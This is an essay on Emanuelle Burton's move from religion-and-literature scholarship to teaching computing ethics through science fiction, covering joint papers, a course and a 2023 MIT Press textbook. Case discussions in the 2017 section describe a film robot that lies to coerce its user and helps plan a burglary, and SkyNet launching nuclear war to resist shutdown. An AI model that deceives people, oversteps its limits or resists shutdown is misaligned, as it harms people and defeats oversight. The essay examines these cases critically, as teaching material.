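# Emanuelle Burton: from religion and literature to teaching computing ethics

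## Training in religion and literature, and the move to computer science

Emanuelle Burton is a scholar of religion and literature who teaches ethics in the computer science department of the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC). Burton is best known for work with the computer scientists Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei, in which they argued for teaching computing ethics through science fiction. Their work includes a 2023 textbook from MIT Press, *Computing and Technology Ethics: Engaging through Science Fiction*. Burton had earlier written about fantasy novels, and some of the arguments about fiction that Burton later presented to computer scientists began as a disagreement with ethicists who read only realist fiction.

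The earliest dated records place Burton at the University of Chicago Divinity School, as a doctoral candidate in April 2012 and a Junior Fellow at the school's Martin Marty Center for 2011–12. The school lists Burton as a PhD of 2015, while Burton's later work cites the dissertation as 2014. Burton may have submitted the dissertation in 2014 and received the degree in 2015.

By then Burton was working in Kentucky. *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction* (2015), the first joint paper with Goldsmith and Mattei, lists Burton's affiliation as Centre College in Danville, a short drive from Goldsmith's department at the University of Kentucky in Lexington. The paper was part of a workshop at the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers, held in Austin on 25–30 January 2015, according to the University of Kentucky's record of the paper. Goldsmith had taught a course on science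 fiction and computer ethics since 2013, so Burton was joining an existing project, perhaps as much because the two colleges were close as because of any intellectual plan.

Burton's affiliation changed with almost every paper after that. The trio's next paper, *Using “The Machine Stops” for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists the University of Chicago, which could mean a post there or only a continuing tie to the university where Burton earned the doctorate. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) lists the University of Kentucky. The manuscript of the next article, *How to Teach Computer Ethics with Science Fiction*, lists UIC. The magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, published that article in August 2018 as *How to Teach Computer Ethics through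 Science Fiction*. Burton therefore moved to UIC between January 2017 and August 2018, more likely in 2017, because the science fiction course had already run twice there by August 2018.

*Computing and Technology Ethics*, AIhub's 2023 interview with the textbook's authors, includes a biography that describes Burton as a lecturer at UIC and a member of the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics. *Teaching Computer Science Ethics using Science Fiction*, by Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, still listed UIC as Burton's institution in February 2026. One computer science bibliography's entry, *Emanuelle Burton*, lists 14 papers from 2015 to 2024 but omits the work on fantasy, so Burton's career appears there to begin in Austin.

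### Religion and literature, and three theories of ethics

Religion and literature is the academic field that studies how literary works raise and answer religious and moral questions. The worry behind it goes back to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates bans the poets from the ideal city because he considers their work dangerous. Burton and colleagues point out that philosophers and religious thinkers have argued about the power of stories over belief ever since. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom they quote, is more hopeful. She thinks a novel can teach something about living well that a treatise leaves out, because readers care about the characters as if they were real people, but without the jealousy and anger that distort judgment in their own affairs.

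Burton's writing also draws on three ethical theories. Deontology centres on duties and on what nobody may do to others. Utilitarianism judges an action by the total good it produces for everyone it affects. Virtue ethics centres on character and the capacities a good person develops.

Goldsmith and Burton (2017), in *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important*, add some points that a beginner easily misses. A deontologist can't rewrite the moral law to suit a goal, whether that law comes from God, as in Judaism, Christianity and Islam, or from each person's own use of reason, as Immanuel Kant held. A utilitarian has to discount personal preferences and favoured groups, which is what separates the theory from an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. In virtue ethics character grows out of habit, so every choice is partly a choice about who one will become. (The first two joint papers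 also call virtue ethics "teleological", since it aims at an end, human flourishing. Other philosophers apply that word to utilitarianism, so the label needs some care.)

The title of Burton's dissertation, *Fantasy and Responsibility: Phronesis and ethical meaning-making in the Chronicles of Narnia*, places it in the virtue tradition. Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires when no rule settles it. Pairing phronesis with the Narnia books, C. S. Lewis's fantasies for children, suggests an interest in how people learn to judge, rather than in the Christian doctrine for which critics often read them. Burton and colleagues cite the dissertation for its in-depth treatment of the ingrained biases against science fiction and other non-realist literature.

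### Is speculative fiction an escape?

Burton had raised the issue of bias before finishing the degree, in *Reckoning Reality in The Hunger Games* (2012), a short essay published in *Sightings* while the film of the first novel was in cinemas. Burton observed that when scholars of religion and ethics praise fiction for enriching moral understanding, they almost always mean the realist novel, with its social concerns and its characters' inner lives. Yet the books that had captured the public's interest in those years were Harry Potter, Twilight and The Hunger Games. All are speculative fiction, which is set in a world that differs from ours, and all are intended for teenagers.

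A common explanation was that adults worn down by financial collapse and political tension were escaping into an adolescent world, where they could have thrills without risking anything themselves. Burton found the same gap in two published defences. Adam Gopnik had written in *The New Yorker* that teenagers find in fantasy a heightened version of their own growing up. Lev Grossman had added in the *New York Times* that adults can take such stories personally too, and may just enjoy the strong voices and brisk pace. Neither explained why, if the pleasure lies in familiarity, an adult would need an invented world to get it.

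Burton's answer draws on the details of Panem, the country where the novels are set. A rich Capitol rules twelve poor districts and every year makes teenagers from the districts hunt one another on television until only one is alive. People in the districts are forced to watch these Games, which are the high point of the cultural calendar for people in the Capitol. A reader who fears for the heroine, Katniss Everdeen, but is also eager to know how the Games end is somewhere between the two audiences. Burton thought that readers could hardly help recognising this, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the novels offer thrills without discomfort.

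Burton also observed that nobody in Panem practises a religion, a point that a critic from another field might have missed. With no faith communities and nothing to look to beyond survival and civic life, people have no other source of significance to set against the Games. Burton used this to explain why Katniss becomes so powerful. Her refusal to follow the Capitol's script is a tiny act, but it has a large effect because the viewers' connection to her is one of the most authentic things within their reach.

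Burton then gives the word "escape" another sense. In stories like these, the hero's private troubles and the world's come together, and the characters have to deal with both at once. Most people instead feel a "staggering incommensurability" between a single life and the tasks it faces in the world. Burton closes by asking whether it is an escape to try to believe that we too can respond meaningfully to the world's problems.

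A sceptic could answer yes to the closing question. If real lives seldom line up with history as Katniss's does, such stories may console readers with what their own lives lack, and the question does little to rebut that. The passage about the reader as spectator is the better argument, because it holds whether or not anyone's life lines up with history.

### Horror as moral education

Burton next wrote about Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*, a fantasy trilogy hostile to Christianity in which the young heroes fight a murderous Church. In *Moral Horror and Moral Maturity* (*Literature and Theology*, 2016), Burton argued that Pullman's most striking challenge to Christianity is to fundamentally redefine goodness. Goodness in the trilogy depends on individual creativity and curiosity. Pullman gives these qualities physical form in Dust, a mysterious substance that gathers around conscious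 beings, and his characters practice them through tasks they choose for themselves rather than tasks assigned by an institution.

This freedom requires anyone who fights the Church in these books to commit violent and destructive acts much like the Church's own. Burton read these acts as part of the heroes' moral education. In Pullman's world, nobody reaches full moral responsibility without encountering horror, and only people willing to do evil for the sake of goodness can defend it.

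Burton was describing Pullman's doctrine here, so the article is poor evidence of Burton's own view of when violence is right and better evidence of what Burton looked for in a novel. Burton was interested in how the evil deeds affect the maturity of the people who commit them, whereas a deontologist would ask whether anything could permit the deeds, and a utilitarian would weigh them against the harm the Church does.

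A year later Goldsmith and Burton applied the same kind of reasoning to engineers. They argued that people who build robots that kill adapt their sense of what is normal to fit the work, and so become more likely to see such robots as the right solution to a problem. This raises a difficulty for the Pullman article, because if actions shape character in that way, a person who does evil for the sake of goodness may stop caring about goodness.

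### Invented worlds and political ones

Burton continued to work on speculative fiction after moving to UIC. With Rick Elgendy, Burton guest-edited an issue of *Political Theology*, a journal named after the field that studies how religious ideas and political orders shape each other. The issue has five essays on subjects from *Planet of the Apes* to Dungeons & Dragons. It probably predates the textbook, because Political Theology's contributor page for Burton lists that book as forthcoming under an earlier title.

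The editors' introduction, *Past the Horizon*, starts from the idea that a political programme, a theology and the setting of a novel each rest on a network of claims about how the world works, many of them unstated. Speculative fiction invents its worlds openly. Burton and Elgendy suggest that readers who get used to noticing this invention may start to notice the made-up parts of ordinary life as well. They call this "productive estrangement".

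Their examples are contemporary. One is the distinction between skilled and unskilled labour, which had long served to justify low pay and began to look like a myth once the people it kept poor became "essential workers". Another is the notion that small steps will save humanity from the devastating effects of climate change.

Estrangement of this sort can show that a belief is an assumption, but not that the assumption is false. The examples also lean one way politically, and a conservative reader could use the same method to draw up quite a different list. Burton and Elgendy acknowledged that they had also found too few authors from outside the United States and too narrow a range of racial and ethnic backgrounds, and said that this limitation bore directly on the themes of the issue.

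Burton and colleagues recommend strange settings to teachers partly because distance gives students a safer space to try out sympathies. This is in some tension with the 2012 essay, in which Panem troubles readers because it is so close to home. One story can have both effects, but a teacher would still want to know which to expect from a given class.

### Burton's later account of the training

After the textbook came out, Burton explained what religious studies had contributed to it in a joint interview with Sara-Jo Swiatek, a co-author who also has a Chicago doctorate, in the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Alumnae Publish on Computing and Technology Ethics*. Burton said that religious studies trains people to pay attention to the basic ways they make sense of the world. It also requires them to look at practices and lived experience as well as concepts, because "you can't fix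 everything with your brain". Someone who thinks they can will miss much of what went wrong, and how and why it did. For instance, a programmer might define consent flawlessly and still build a form that everybody clicks through without reading.

Burton shared these recollections with the school that had granted the degree, in an interview about a new book. The early writing partly supports them. In 2012, Burton paid attention to practice in remarks on the absence of religion in Panem. Burton also described a broadly virtue-ethical approach to teaching in the interview, which fits a dissertation with "phronesis" in its title.

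The distrust of pure reasoning is fainter. The 2012 essay opens with the idea that abstract argument cannot replace fiction, but Burton credits that idea to other scholars. The Hunger Games essay mentions computing only in a passing comparison of Panem to Orwell's Oceania "in the age of cloud computing". In the first joint papers, Burton and colleagues draw on Plato and Nussbaum to defend the use of fiction. They bring in religion mainly as one root of rule-based ethics, through the Ten Commandments, and do not present religious studies as the source of their method.

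## The case made with Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei

The project Burton joined had begun as a way to interest undergraduates in research. Goldsmith studies how computers can make decisions, including when a plan's outcome is uncertain. Mattei earned three degrees at Kentucky, worked on electronics for tiny satellites at a NASA centre, and was an AI researcher in Sydney by the time of the first joint paper. Mattei later moved to IBM and then to Tulane University in New Orleans.

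In papers published in 2011 and 2014, Goldsmith and Mattei described an undergraduate course that used science fiction to introduce students to research methods and ethical issues. Burton and colleagues later explained that the stories were meant to make both subjects less threatening. Goldsmith then created a separate ethics course, "Science Fiction and Computer Ethics," which first ran at Kentucky in spring 2013 with 29 students. That first offering won Goldsmith three teaching awards.

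The papers that followed list all three as authors, with no account of who wrote what. Burton was the only humanities scholar of the three, so it may be partly right to credit Burton with the ethical theory and close reading in them.

### The first papers, 2015–2017

The trio's first complaint was that discussions of AI ethics dwelt on future technology and neglected existing dangers. Their 2015 workshop paper mentioned the Terminator films and human extinction only briefly before turning to surveillance and jobs. They warned that a small group of programmers could now monitor whole networks of people, and that anyone who associated with a target might be in danger too. They saw a good motive for driverless cars, since road accidents killed over 33,000 Americans a year. But they also calculated that roughly 3% of the country's workforce were taxi, truck, bus and delivery drivers or material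 movers, whose jobs engineers were trying to automate.

Their case for fiction was still loose. They argued that strange settings help students put aside their political preconceptions, and that students like science fiction. They also recommended stories as a way to immerse students in "case studies", a term they later used for the approach they wanted to move away from.

The 2016 paper added a complete sample lesson on E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live underground in identical rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and video calls. Vashti is content there, but her son Kuno has found a way up to the surface, and the authorities threaten to expel him for it. In the end the Machine breaks down and kills nearly everyone who depends on it. Burton and colleagues chose the story partly because it is easier to discuss Vashti than the ethics of attention with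 students who are absorbed in their phones.

They then read the story through each of the three theories. To a utilitarian, the Machine looks like a success because it meets everyone's needs efficiently, but it has defined goodness as efficiency. A deontologist sees a conflict between the Machine's rules and a moral law that Kuno finds in himself. The virtue ethics reading is the best of the three because it explains how Kuno came to rebel, which the other two leave out. He begins by walking up and down a railway platform until he is tired. The exercise makes him stronger, and the strength gives him new goals.

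In a February 2017 paper, Goldsmith and Burton examined a real decision instead of a work of fiction. Many AI researchers, including Goldsmith, had recently had to decide whether to sign an open letter asking the United Nations to ban AI weapons. A utilitarian researcher, Goldsmith and Burton wrote, has to decide whose welfare counts, including whether enemy soldiers' welfare does, and how to weigh lives against lost military funding for students. A deontologist who starts from "do not kill" will probably sign. One who starts from just war theory, which permits some wars under strict conditions, might refuse because AI could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. A virtue ethicist would ask what sort of professional the signature would help them become.

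They argued that researchers who disagreed about the letter often already disagreed about how to make a moral decision. They didn't say which choice was right.

### What the authors thought about AI in 2017

The other 2017 paper, in *AI Magazine*, had six authors. AI researchers Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers and Toby Walsh joined the original three, so its views on AI are those of the whole group. Burton was by then a postdoctoral researcher in Kentucky's computer science department and was still finishing a book on Narnia, according to the paper's author notes. The magazine version included one worked case, and a longer online version included two more.

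The printed case comes from the film *Robot & Frank*. Frank is a retired jewel thief with dementia, and his children get him a robot whose overriding goal is his health. The robot tells Frank that its owners will wipe its memory if he dies from eating badly, and later admits that it said so only to coerce him. It also helps him plan a burglary, because planning keeps him active. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei observed that the robot has a duty, but a purely local one that overrides honesty and respect for other people's property. They also thought that it lacks practical wisdom and protects Frank's body at the expense of his character.

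One of the online cases is about SkyNet, the military system in *Terminator 2* that starts a nuclear war when its makers try to switch it off. Burton and colleagues concluded that the mistake was to give SkyNet control of nuclear weapons when nobody could anticipate what it would do in untested conditions, however perfect its record up to then. They did not think extreme intelligence was the problem, and they thought SkyNet's knowledge and problem-solving were not far beyond the technology of 2017. They compared the case with the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and drove markets down.

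This is sensible advice about systems that people put in charge of something dangerous. It is less helpful for a system capable enough to obtain power that nobody gave it, a possibility that worries many readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the authors cite. The film can't settle whether the advice would help with such a system, because SkyNet already controlled the missiles.

The group said little about superintelligence itself. They called the singularity, the point at which machines would far outstrip people, a "low-probability problem" with extremely high stakes. They described broadly intelligent, humanlike AI as "perhaps unlikely", an estimate that now looks too low. They were more definite about the third case, bias in machine learning. Courts were using software to predict which prisoners would offend again, and one widely used program wrongly flagged black defendants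 as high-risk twice as often as white ones. A program that learns from a record of unequal treatment will repeat it, and its users may then think the result is impartial.

The group also listed questions for discussion in any AI class, including how to test AI systems, whether they need oversight, and how to keep their behaviour consistent with human values. The group did not propose technical answers.

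### The argument of 2018

The article in the ACM's magazine brought these pieces together for computer science teachers with no training in ethics. It starts from what ethics is for. Courses in professional ethics usually try to steer students towards agreed values such as honesty. Burton and colleagues gave equal weight to ethical description, which means using a framework to work out what is happening in a situation and what is at stake, before judging what to do. (Philosophers generally mean something else by "descriptive ethics", the study of what people actually believe is right. Kuipers, Nourbhaksh and Goldsmith (2017), in *Ethics Panel*, a set of slides from the previous year, still gave that definition.)

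In an example from the *AI Magazine* article, a company uses people's emails and location to choose which advertisements they see. Ethicists from different traditions would describe this case differently, picking out different facts before reaching a verdict. A utilitarian weighs free services and useful offers against the users' discomfort. A deontologist may look first at the agreement the users accepted, and a virtue ethicist at how constant distraction affects a person's ability to concentrate.

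The authors defended description on the practical ground that computing changes too quickly for teachers to predict the problems their students will meet. A student who has learned only the profession's current norms may not notice a new problem. They conceded that description and judgment overlap, since the choice of theory affects which details seem important.

Students in the course read the codes of conduct of the ACM and of the IEEE, the main engineers' society, and disagree about how useful they are. Nearly all agree that a code is not enough to get a professional through a hard case. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei thought this was true of every code, and that the remedy was for professionals to reason better rather than for codes to be improved. They were not arguing for abandoning codes, since people who reason better can also make better use of them.

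Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei illustrated the limits of rules with a law enforcement robot that must never shoot a human. In 2016 they had used almost the same rule as an example of one that works, because the forbidden act is so concrete, but by 2018 they had changed their minds. Shooting one person might save several others, so someone has to decide how the robot should estimate the risks, which information it should use or ignore, and how robots that shoot people would affect a society.

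The example shows that the rule has a drawback, but not that it is wrong. A defender could accept all those questions and reply that a robot would answer them badly, which is a good reason to forbid it to try. On that view, people exercise their judgment when they choose the rule, and the robot obeys it. The SkyNet case, with its warning about untested conditions, tends to support the defender.

Students also tend to arrive favouring utilitarianism, and the authors suspected that this was because it looks more like computation than the alternatives do. But students apply it loosely. They seldom define "the greatest good", so each can rely on a private definition without examining it, and they often count only the people nearest to the decision. Asked whether a factory should replace its workers with robots, they may add up the gains to owners, shareholders and customers but forget the workers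 and the shops where the workers spent their wages. A careful utilitarian would object to these omissions as strongly as anyone, so the criticism is of how students apply the theory, not of the theory itself. The authors said they wanted students to know the uses and limits of all three theories.

They turn to fiction only after this. A case study is a short scenario, real or invented, in which somebody has already picked out the ethical problem. In a story, the problem is mixed up with everything else in the characters' lives, and the reader has to find it. Since people have to notice ethical problems for themselves at work too, the authors thought stories gave better practice. They also expected stories to develop moral imagination, the ability to picture other people's situations and the effects of one's choices on them.

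This is the most distinctive part of the argument, and I think it's plausible, though the article includes no comparison with a class taught from case studies.

Case studies and stories differ here only in degree, since a teacher could write a case study whose problem is hard to spot or choose a story whose problem is plain from the first page.

### The course

"Science Fiction and Computer Ethics" lays out a semester-long course based on this argument. After a brief introduction to the theories and the two codes, the class spends several weeks on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. For each theory, students spend one day on a critical reading and another on a short story, which they analyse from within that theory. They read Elizabeth Bear's "Dolly" with deontology and "The Machine Stops" with virtue ethics, and keep returning to both stories for the rest of the term.

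The second part covers current problems, such as surveillance, social media and self-driving cars. Two stories about robots that look after parents with dementia move the discussion from the machines to how such help affects a family. Michael Burstein's "Teleabsence" is about a technology designed to reduce inequality that may increase it. The reading list changed each time the course ran. By August 2018 it had run seven times, five of them at Kentucky, although Burton and colleagues put the total above eight elsewhere in the same article.

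In *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction (Research summary)*, a favourable summary of the 2015 paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wright (2020) praised an approach in which students meet a problem and form intuitions about it before turning to a moral framework. The course the trio described in 2018 largely reverses this order. The order matters because learning the frameworks first gives students a vocabulary but may also influence what they look for.

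### "Here-and-Now" in the classroom

Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei printed their full teaching materials for one story, Ken Liu's "Here-and-Now". Its main character, Aaron, uses an app called Tilly Here-and-Now. The app lets anyone anonymously offer a "bounty" for a piece of information, and anyone nearby can collect the bounty by providing it.

Students first receive a story frame, a short introduction with questions that direct their attention without supplying answers. This one includes a question about how much information is worth and a note that the app resembles several real ones. The questions are open but quite specific, such as whether it matters that requests are anonymous and what difference it makes that the payment is a "bounty" and not a "fee". Students also consider whether the rest of the story supports Aaron's early conclusion that the app connects him to his community.

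Before class they also write an ethical description exercise, using a theory that the instructor assigns so that they can't pick one that suits an opinion they already hold. They summarise the central problem in two to four sentences, explain what someone could gain or lose, and identify a character in a position to act. They then describe what that character does, what else the character might have done, and which course would be best under the theory. Last, they describe the argument they think the ending makes. Throughout, they have to use the theory's language and leave out their personal verdict.

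The instructor works from a pedagogy guide, a set of notes on details and themes that can complicate an easy answer. Students usually want to talk about the app straight away, so the guide recommends spending the first 20 to 30 minutes on Aaron. He enjoys finding things out about other people but hides his part in the school play from his mother. His acquaintance Lucas has bought a video of two girls kissing and remarks that it would be better if he knew them. Aaron has wondered why people make their requests, but never whether he should fulfil them, until a request appears for a car with a licence plate he recognises as his father's. His mother suspects an affair.

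An instructor can bring in any of these details when the class settles on an interpretation too soon. For example, if students decide the story is about privacy, the instructor can raise the guide's point that knowledge also hurts the person who acquires it. Students may annotate their exercises during the discussion, and they hand them in at the end.

Two students using different theories could come to class with quite different problems. A utilitarian might say that the bounty reflects only what the information is worth to the buyer, not the harm to the girls in the video and to Aaron's family, so the app can encourage exchanges that do more harm than good. A deontologist might begin with the girls, who never agreed to the sale, and add that Aaron objects to a search for his father after happily collecting bounties on strangers, and so follows a rule he would not accept for everyone. If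 nobody ever found out about the video, the utilitarian problem might disappear, but the deontological one would remain.

### Patients and users

In the next joint paper, *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues (2019) turned from the classroom to design and asked what makers of technology could learn from medical ethics. Kristel Clayville, who taught philosophy and religion at Eureka College in Illinois, joined the trio for this paper. Burton, Clayville and colleagues (2018) had presented a version at an AAAI symposium before the paper appeared at a conference on AI and ethics in Honolulu in January 2019.

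Doctors know far more than their patients, just as engineers know far more than their users. Medicine deals with this imbalance through the idea of autonomy, which involves both recognising that patients have a right to decide and making sure that they are able to. Burton and colleagues use the example of Joe, a fictional patient with early dementia and an implant that can restart his heart. Joe asks his doctor to switch it off at the next visit, then goes home and changes his mind. Medical ethicists would ask whether Joe understands his situation and which of his wishes should count. Technologists would also ask who controls the device and its data, but Burton and colleagues noticed that such questions can leave Joe with nothing to decide.

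They proposed two adaptations. The first is to make informed consent a continuing process, in which users can choose the settings they care about and get reminders to review them. This is deliberately inefficient, since people's goals change. The second is "decisional-executive capacity", or being fit both to make a decision and to carry it out. A patient only has to decide, because a doctor does the rest, whereas someone drunk or furious can press "send" without help. Users could set up a 15-minute delay on messages in advance, to protect themselves from what they might send in that state.

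The delay is a good idea because the user chooses it. Burton and her co-authors were less convincing when they suggested that an AI might judge whether a patient is fit to decide. They noted that doctors are biased towards patients who agree with them, and said an AI would be less prone to that. That may be true, but three of the four had warned two years earlier that software trained on past decisions inherits the prejudices in them.

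### Does the course leave students without standards?

The 2019 paper defends users' autonomy, whereas the course is supposed not to take sides. One objection to this neutrality is that if teachers present three theories and decline to say which answers are right, students may conclude that any answer will do, or learn to defend whatever they already wanted. Burton and colleagues reported that one student in the course's early years complained in an evaluation that it provided no answers to its dilemmas.

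Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei replied, following the ethicist Daniel Callahan, that no teacher understands morality well enough to hand it down, and that university students are old enough to form their own views. A fixed set of answers would also fail when a new technology raised a new question. An open question can still have bad answers. The instructor keeps introducing details that a neat solution ignores, and the authors expected students to learn to see through "specious defenses of potentially unethical projects".

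Another of the trio's arguments is less convincing. They cited the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who protested in the 1940s that a universal declaration of human rights would express only Western values, and concluded from this that universal precepts always reinforce some of the inequality they are meant to remove. They claimed that scholars of ethics and anthropology agree, but many philosophers who defend universal human rights do not. The argument also assumes a universal standard, that inequality is wrong for everyone, and it fits poorly in a course that teaches deontology, in which true laws are universal by definition.

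The worry about defending what one already wanted is harder to dismiss, as an example from Goldsmith and Burton shows. The activist Aaron Swartz set out to make copyrighted scholarly articles free to all. He acted wrongly if one starts from the duty to obey the laws of one's country, but he was obliged to do it if one starts from the principle that scholarship should be public. Goldsmith and Burton answered that deontologists can't change principles from case to case and must look for the most general ones. That rules out much convenient reasoning, but it would not stop a student who applied a bad principle consistently. A teacher then has to be willing to say that the principle is bad.

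## The 2023 textbook and Burton's approach to ethics

In the 2023 interview with the University of Chicago Divinity School, Burton said that many of the computer scientists who teach computing ethics have no training in ethics or any other humanities subject, so they may lack the confidence to tell a student that a principle is bad. Computing undergraduates are the main readers of *Computing and Technology Ethics*, but Burton counted their instructors as a second audience and wanted the book to help them take a class further than computer science alone would.

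Burton also thought the timing was good, because the field had not yet settled what teaching ethics should involve. UIC made ethics part of its curriculum early, and ABET, which accredits engineering and computing programmes, requires it. But many computer science departments never apply for ABET accreditation, and Burton said that many places still had no ethics requirement. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites a review in which 33% of 250 programmes required a separate course in computing ethics. The review left out ethics taught inside technical courses, so the share of programmes that teach some ethics is probably higher.

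### How the book works

MIT Press published the book on 14 February 2023. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei wrote it with two newcomers, Cory Siler and Sara-Jo Swiatek, whom AIhub introduced in its interview. Siler was a doctoral student in computer science at Kentucky and a regular guest lecturer on the science fiction course there. Swiatek had a doctorate in ethics and had taught a course on communication and ethics in computing in 2019. The five share credit for the text, and a contributor's note in the magazine *Uncharted* credits Burton with the pedagogy guides.

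An introductory chapter asks why computing students should study ethics, and why they should do it through science fiction. Five content chapters follow:

- "Ethical Frameworks" sets out the theories that the later chapters use.
- "Managing Knowledge" covers what data and information are, how people and machines handle large amounts of both, and how bias gets into automated reasoning. It also takes up the question of whether there is really any such thing as "raw data".
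- "Personhood and Privacy" compares definitions of a person and gives a history of the idea of privacy.
- "Technology and Society" is about sociotechnical systems, meaning machines together with the people, rules and institutions around them. It includes common traps in designing and judging technology.
- "Professional Ethics" covers the main codes of conduct, the history of professions and practical advice.

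The last of these covers much of what a traditional professional ethics course would teach, yet it is the shortest of the five, at about 36 pages in the Penguin Random House table of contents, compared with 74 for "Ethical Frameworks". That balance fits the trio's earlier view that a code is not enough to guide a professional through a hard case.

The twelve stories take up about a third of the book. "Dolly" and "Here-and-Now" come from the earlier course, as does Martin Shoemaker's "Today I Am Paul", about a robot that looks after a parent with dementia. The authors left out "The Machine Stops" because they chose contemporary writers. These writers include Wole Talabi from Nigeria and Vajra Chandrasekera from Sri Lanka, who add some of the wider range that Burton and Elgendy had found missing from their journal issue.

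Story points connect the two halves by marking places in the chapters where a story deals with the idea under discussion. Each story has two or three. A teacher could use "Today I Am Paul" in a class on how societies organise care, for example, and return to it when the class discusses what a person is. The authors told AIhub that their links were only a starting point. They also expected some teachers to use only parts of the book, as Mattei does with a few sections and one story in a data science course.

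The pedagogy guide is most useful to instructors who have never taught fiction. According to the overview from MIT Press, the notes on each story include a section called "It's not that simple", which lists places where readers tend to assume that only one interpretation is possible. A "Distraction warning" lists topics that can take over a discussion, with advice on when to move on. For stories paired with a framework, the notes also cover common misunderstandings of it. Literature teachers learn much of this through practice, but a computer scientist teaching the course for the first time may have no other source for it.

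The guide also warns against "shaking down" a story for its content, or treating it as a store of abstract ideas. Reading this way can make an issue vivid, but it leaves out the messy details of ordinary life, which were the trio's reason for preferring stories to case studies. The book's design makes this mistake rather tempting, because story points tie each story to particular concepts, and a student who has to analyse "Dolly" as a deontologist already knows roughly what to look for. Whether students avoid it depends largely on whether the teacher uses the guide to draw attention back to those details.

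### Four more frameworks

The earlier course taught deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The textbook adds communitarianism, which holds that people get their identities and many of their duties from the communities they belong to. It then introduces three more recent approaches:

- Responsibility ethics asks what people must answer for, and to whom, as their power to affect others grows.
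- Feminist ethics examines how gender and power shape moral life, and gives weight to care and dependence, which older theories often neglected.
- Capability ethics judges an arrangement by what people are really able to do and be. Nussbaum, whom the trio had long quoted on fiction, developed it along with the economist Amartya Sen.

The additions raise further questions about cases such as a robot that cares for a man with dementia. A utilitarian might approve because he is comfortable and his children are less tired. A communitarian would ask what happens to a family that hands over his care. A feminist ethicist would ask who cared for him before, perhaps a daughter or a badly paid nurse, and whether the robot frees her or takes away her income. Someone thinking about capabilities would ask whether he can still cook or choose his own company, and someone thinking about responsibility would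 ask who is accountable if the robot lets him fall.

Swiatek told the Divinity School that many textbooks reduce ethics to a contest between watered-down versions of deontology and utilitarianism, with rules on one side and consequences on the other. Swiatek thought this approach might be adequate for one person's action in a contained setting but was little help in evaluating the values at work in a large sociotechnical system. The criticism is fair to the simplified versions, but utilitarians have applied their theory to laws and institutions since Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century.

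The authors told AIhub that they also wanted to get beyond the "traditional western 'big 3'". Of the four additions, communitarianism is best suited to that, because scholars often group Confucian and some African thought under it. The other three developed largely in European and North American universities. Covering seven approaches in 74 pages leaves about ten pages for each, so a class gains range but loses some depth.

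### Burton's virtue-ethical view of teaching

Burton called their approach to ethics education "very broadly" virtue-ethical, meaning that it cultivates sensitivities and capacities. "Judgements, at least bad judgments, are easy," Burton said. Students need knowledge too, but Burton was more interested in making them alert to and curious about the kinds of knowledge that exist, and willing to take responsibility for learning more.

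This follows from the trio's earlier point that teachers can't predict the problems their students will meet. It is important to know that face recognition systems often work badly on dark skin, but a student who habitually asks whom the designers left out of their tests may find the next such failure before anyone has written about it. Knowledge alone also doesn't ensure good conduct, since someone can get full marks in an ethics exam and then ignore the subject at work when a deadline is close.

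Burton particularly emphasized sympathetic imagination, which is close to what the trio had earlier called moral imagination. Burton wanted students to extend it to people who live with technology quite differently, and thought good fiction gives practice in this because its readers "inhabit complicated worlds alongside other people".

Burton's aims had changed little three years later. *Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of teaching from the book at six universities. In the account from UIC, the instructor hopes that students will keep "doing ethics" after the course ends and will learn to tolerate the discomfort of messy problems with no perfect answer. The course introduces "Managing Knowledge" early, on the grounds that responsible people have to take responsibility for how they interpret things. It also asks students which of the traps in "Technology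 and Society" they are personally most prone to. This is virtue ethics in practice, because the question is about the designer's character, whereas another teacher might use the traps to check a design.

Burton's teaching relies on one of the textbook's frameworks more than the others, while the textbook doesn't present any of them as the best. The two approaches are compatible, because a deontologist also has to notice that somebody never gave consent, and a utilitarian has to notice who is getting hurt.

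Sympathy is less reliable than this approach requires. Readers feel most for the characters they know best, but a change to a popular app may do a little harm to millions of people whom no story describes. Utilitarianism is useful here because it counts them all, so a teacher with Burton's outlook has good reason to keep the other frameworks in the course. Professionals also have to make decisions, often before they feel ready. Burton's qualification, "at least bad judgments", suggests that good judgment is the goal of this attention, but in the interview Burton said much more about preparing for a decision than about making one.

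### Privacy and the self

Asked what was most exciting about the book, Burton chose "Personhood and Privacy". Burton said it "completely restages" how practitioners usually think about privacy. They usually ask who has the right to a person's data and who may sell it. Burton saw underlying questions about how people conceive of the self and inhabit a world.

"Here-and-Now" can show the difference. Aaron's mother learns through the app about his part in the school play, and he trusts her less afterwards. It is hard to say that anyone took Aaron's property, because other people at the school had as much right to know about the cast as he did. But he has lost the freedom to be one person at school and another at home, and paying him for his data would not restore it. If choosing what to show to whom partly shapes who a person is, an app that removes this choice changes the people who live with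 it.

The language also connects the textbook to Burton's work on invented worlds. Political Theology's summary of *Past the Horizon* describes people as building "worlds to inhabit", and one could see a data system as part of such a world.

The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had taken a similar view in 1890, when they argued that the right to privacy protects a person's personality, not their property. But Burton's claim was about how people in computing reason, and in that field the change may well be new to many students. Burton predicted that it would become part of the baseline if enough teachers adopted the book.

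An engineer could object that ownership, despite its faults, leads to clear instructions to ask permission and to delete a record when its owner asks. The question "How does a self inhabit a world?" doesn't help anyone decide which fields to put in a database. Alan Tsang, whose course at Carleton University in Canada grew out of early drafts of the book, puts more technical material into the privacy unit. This includes differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any individual, and contextual integrity, the idea that information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it.

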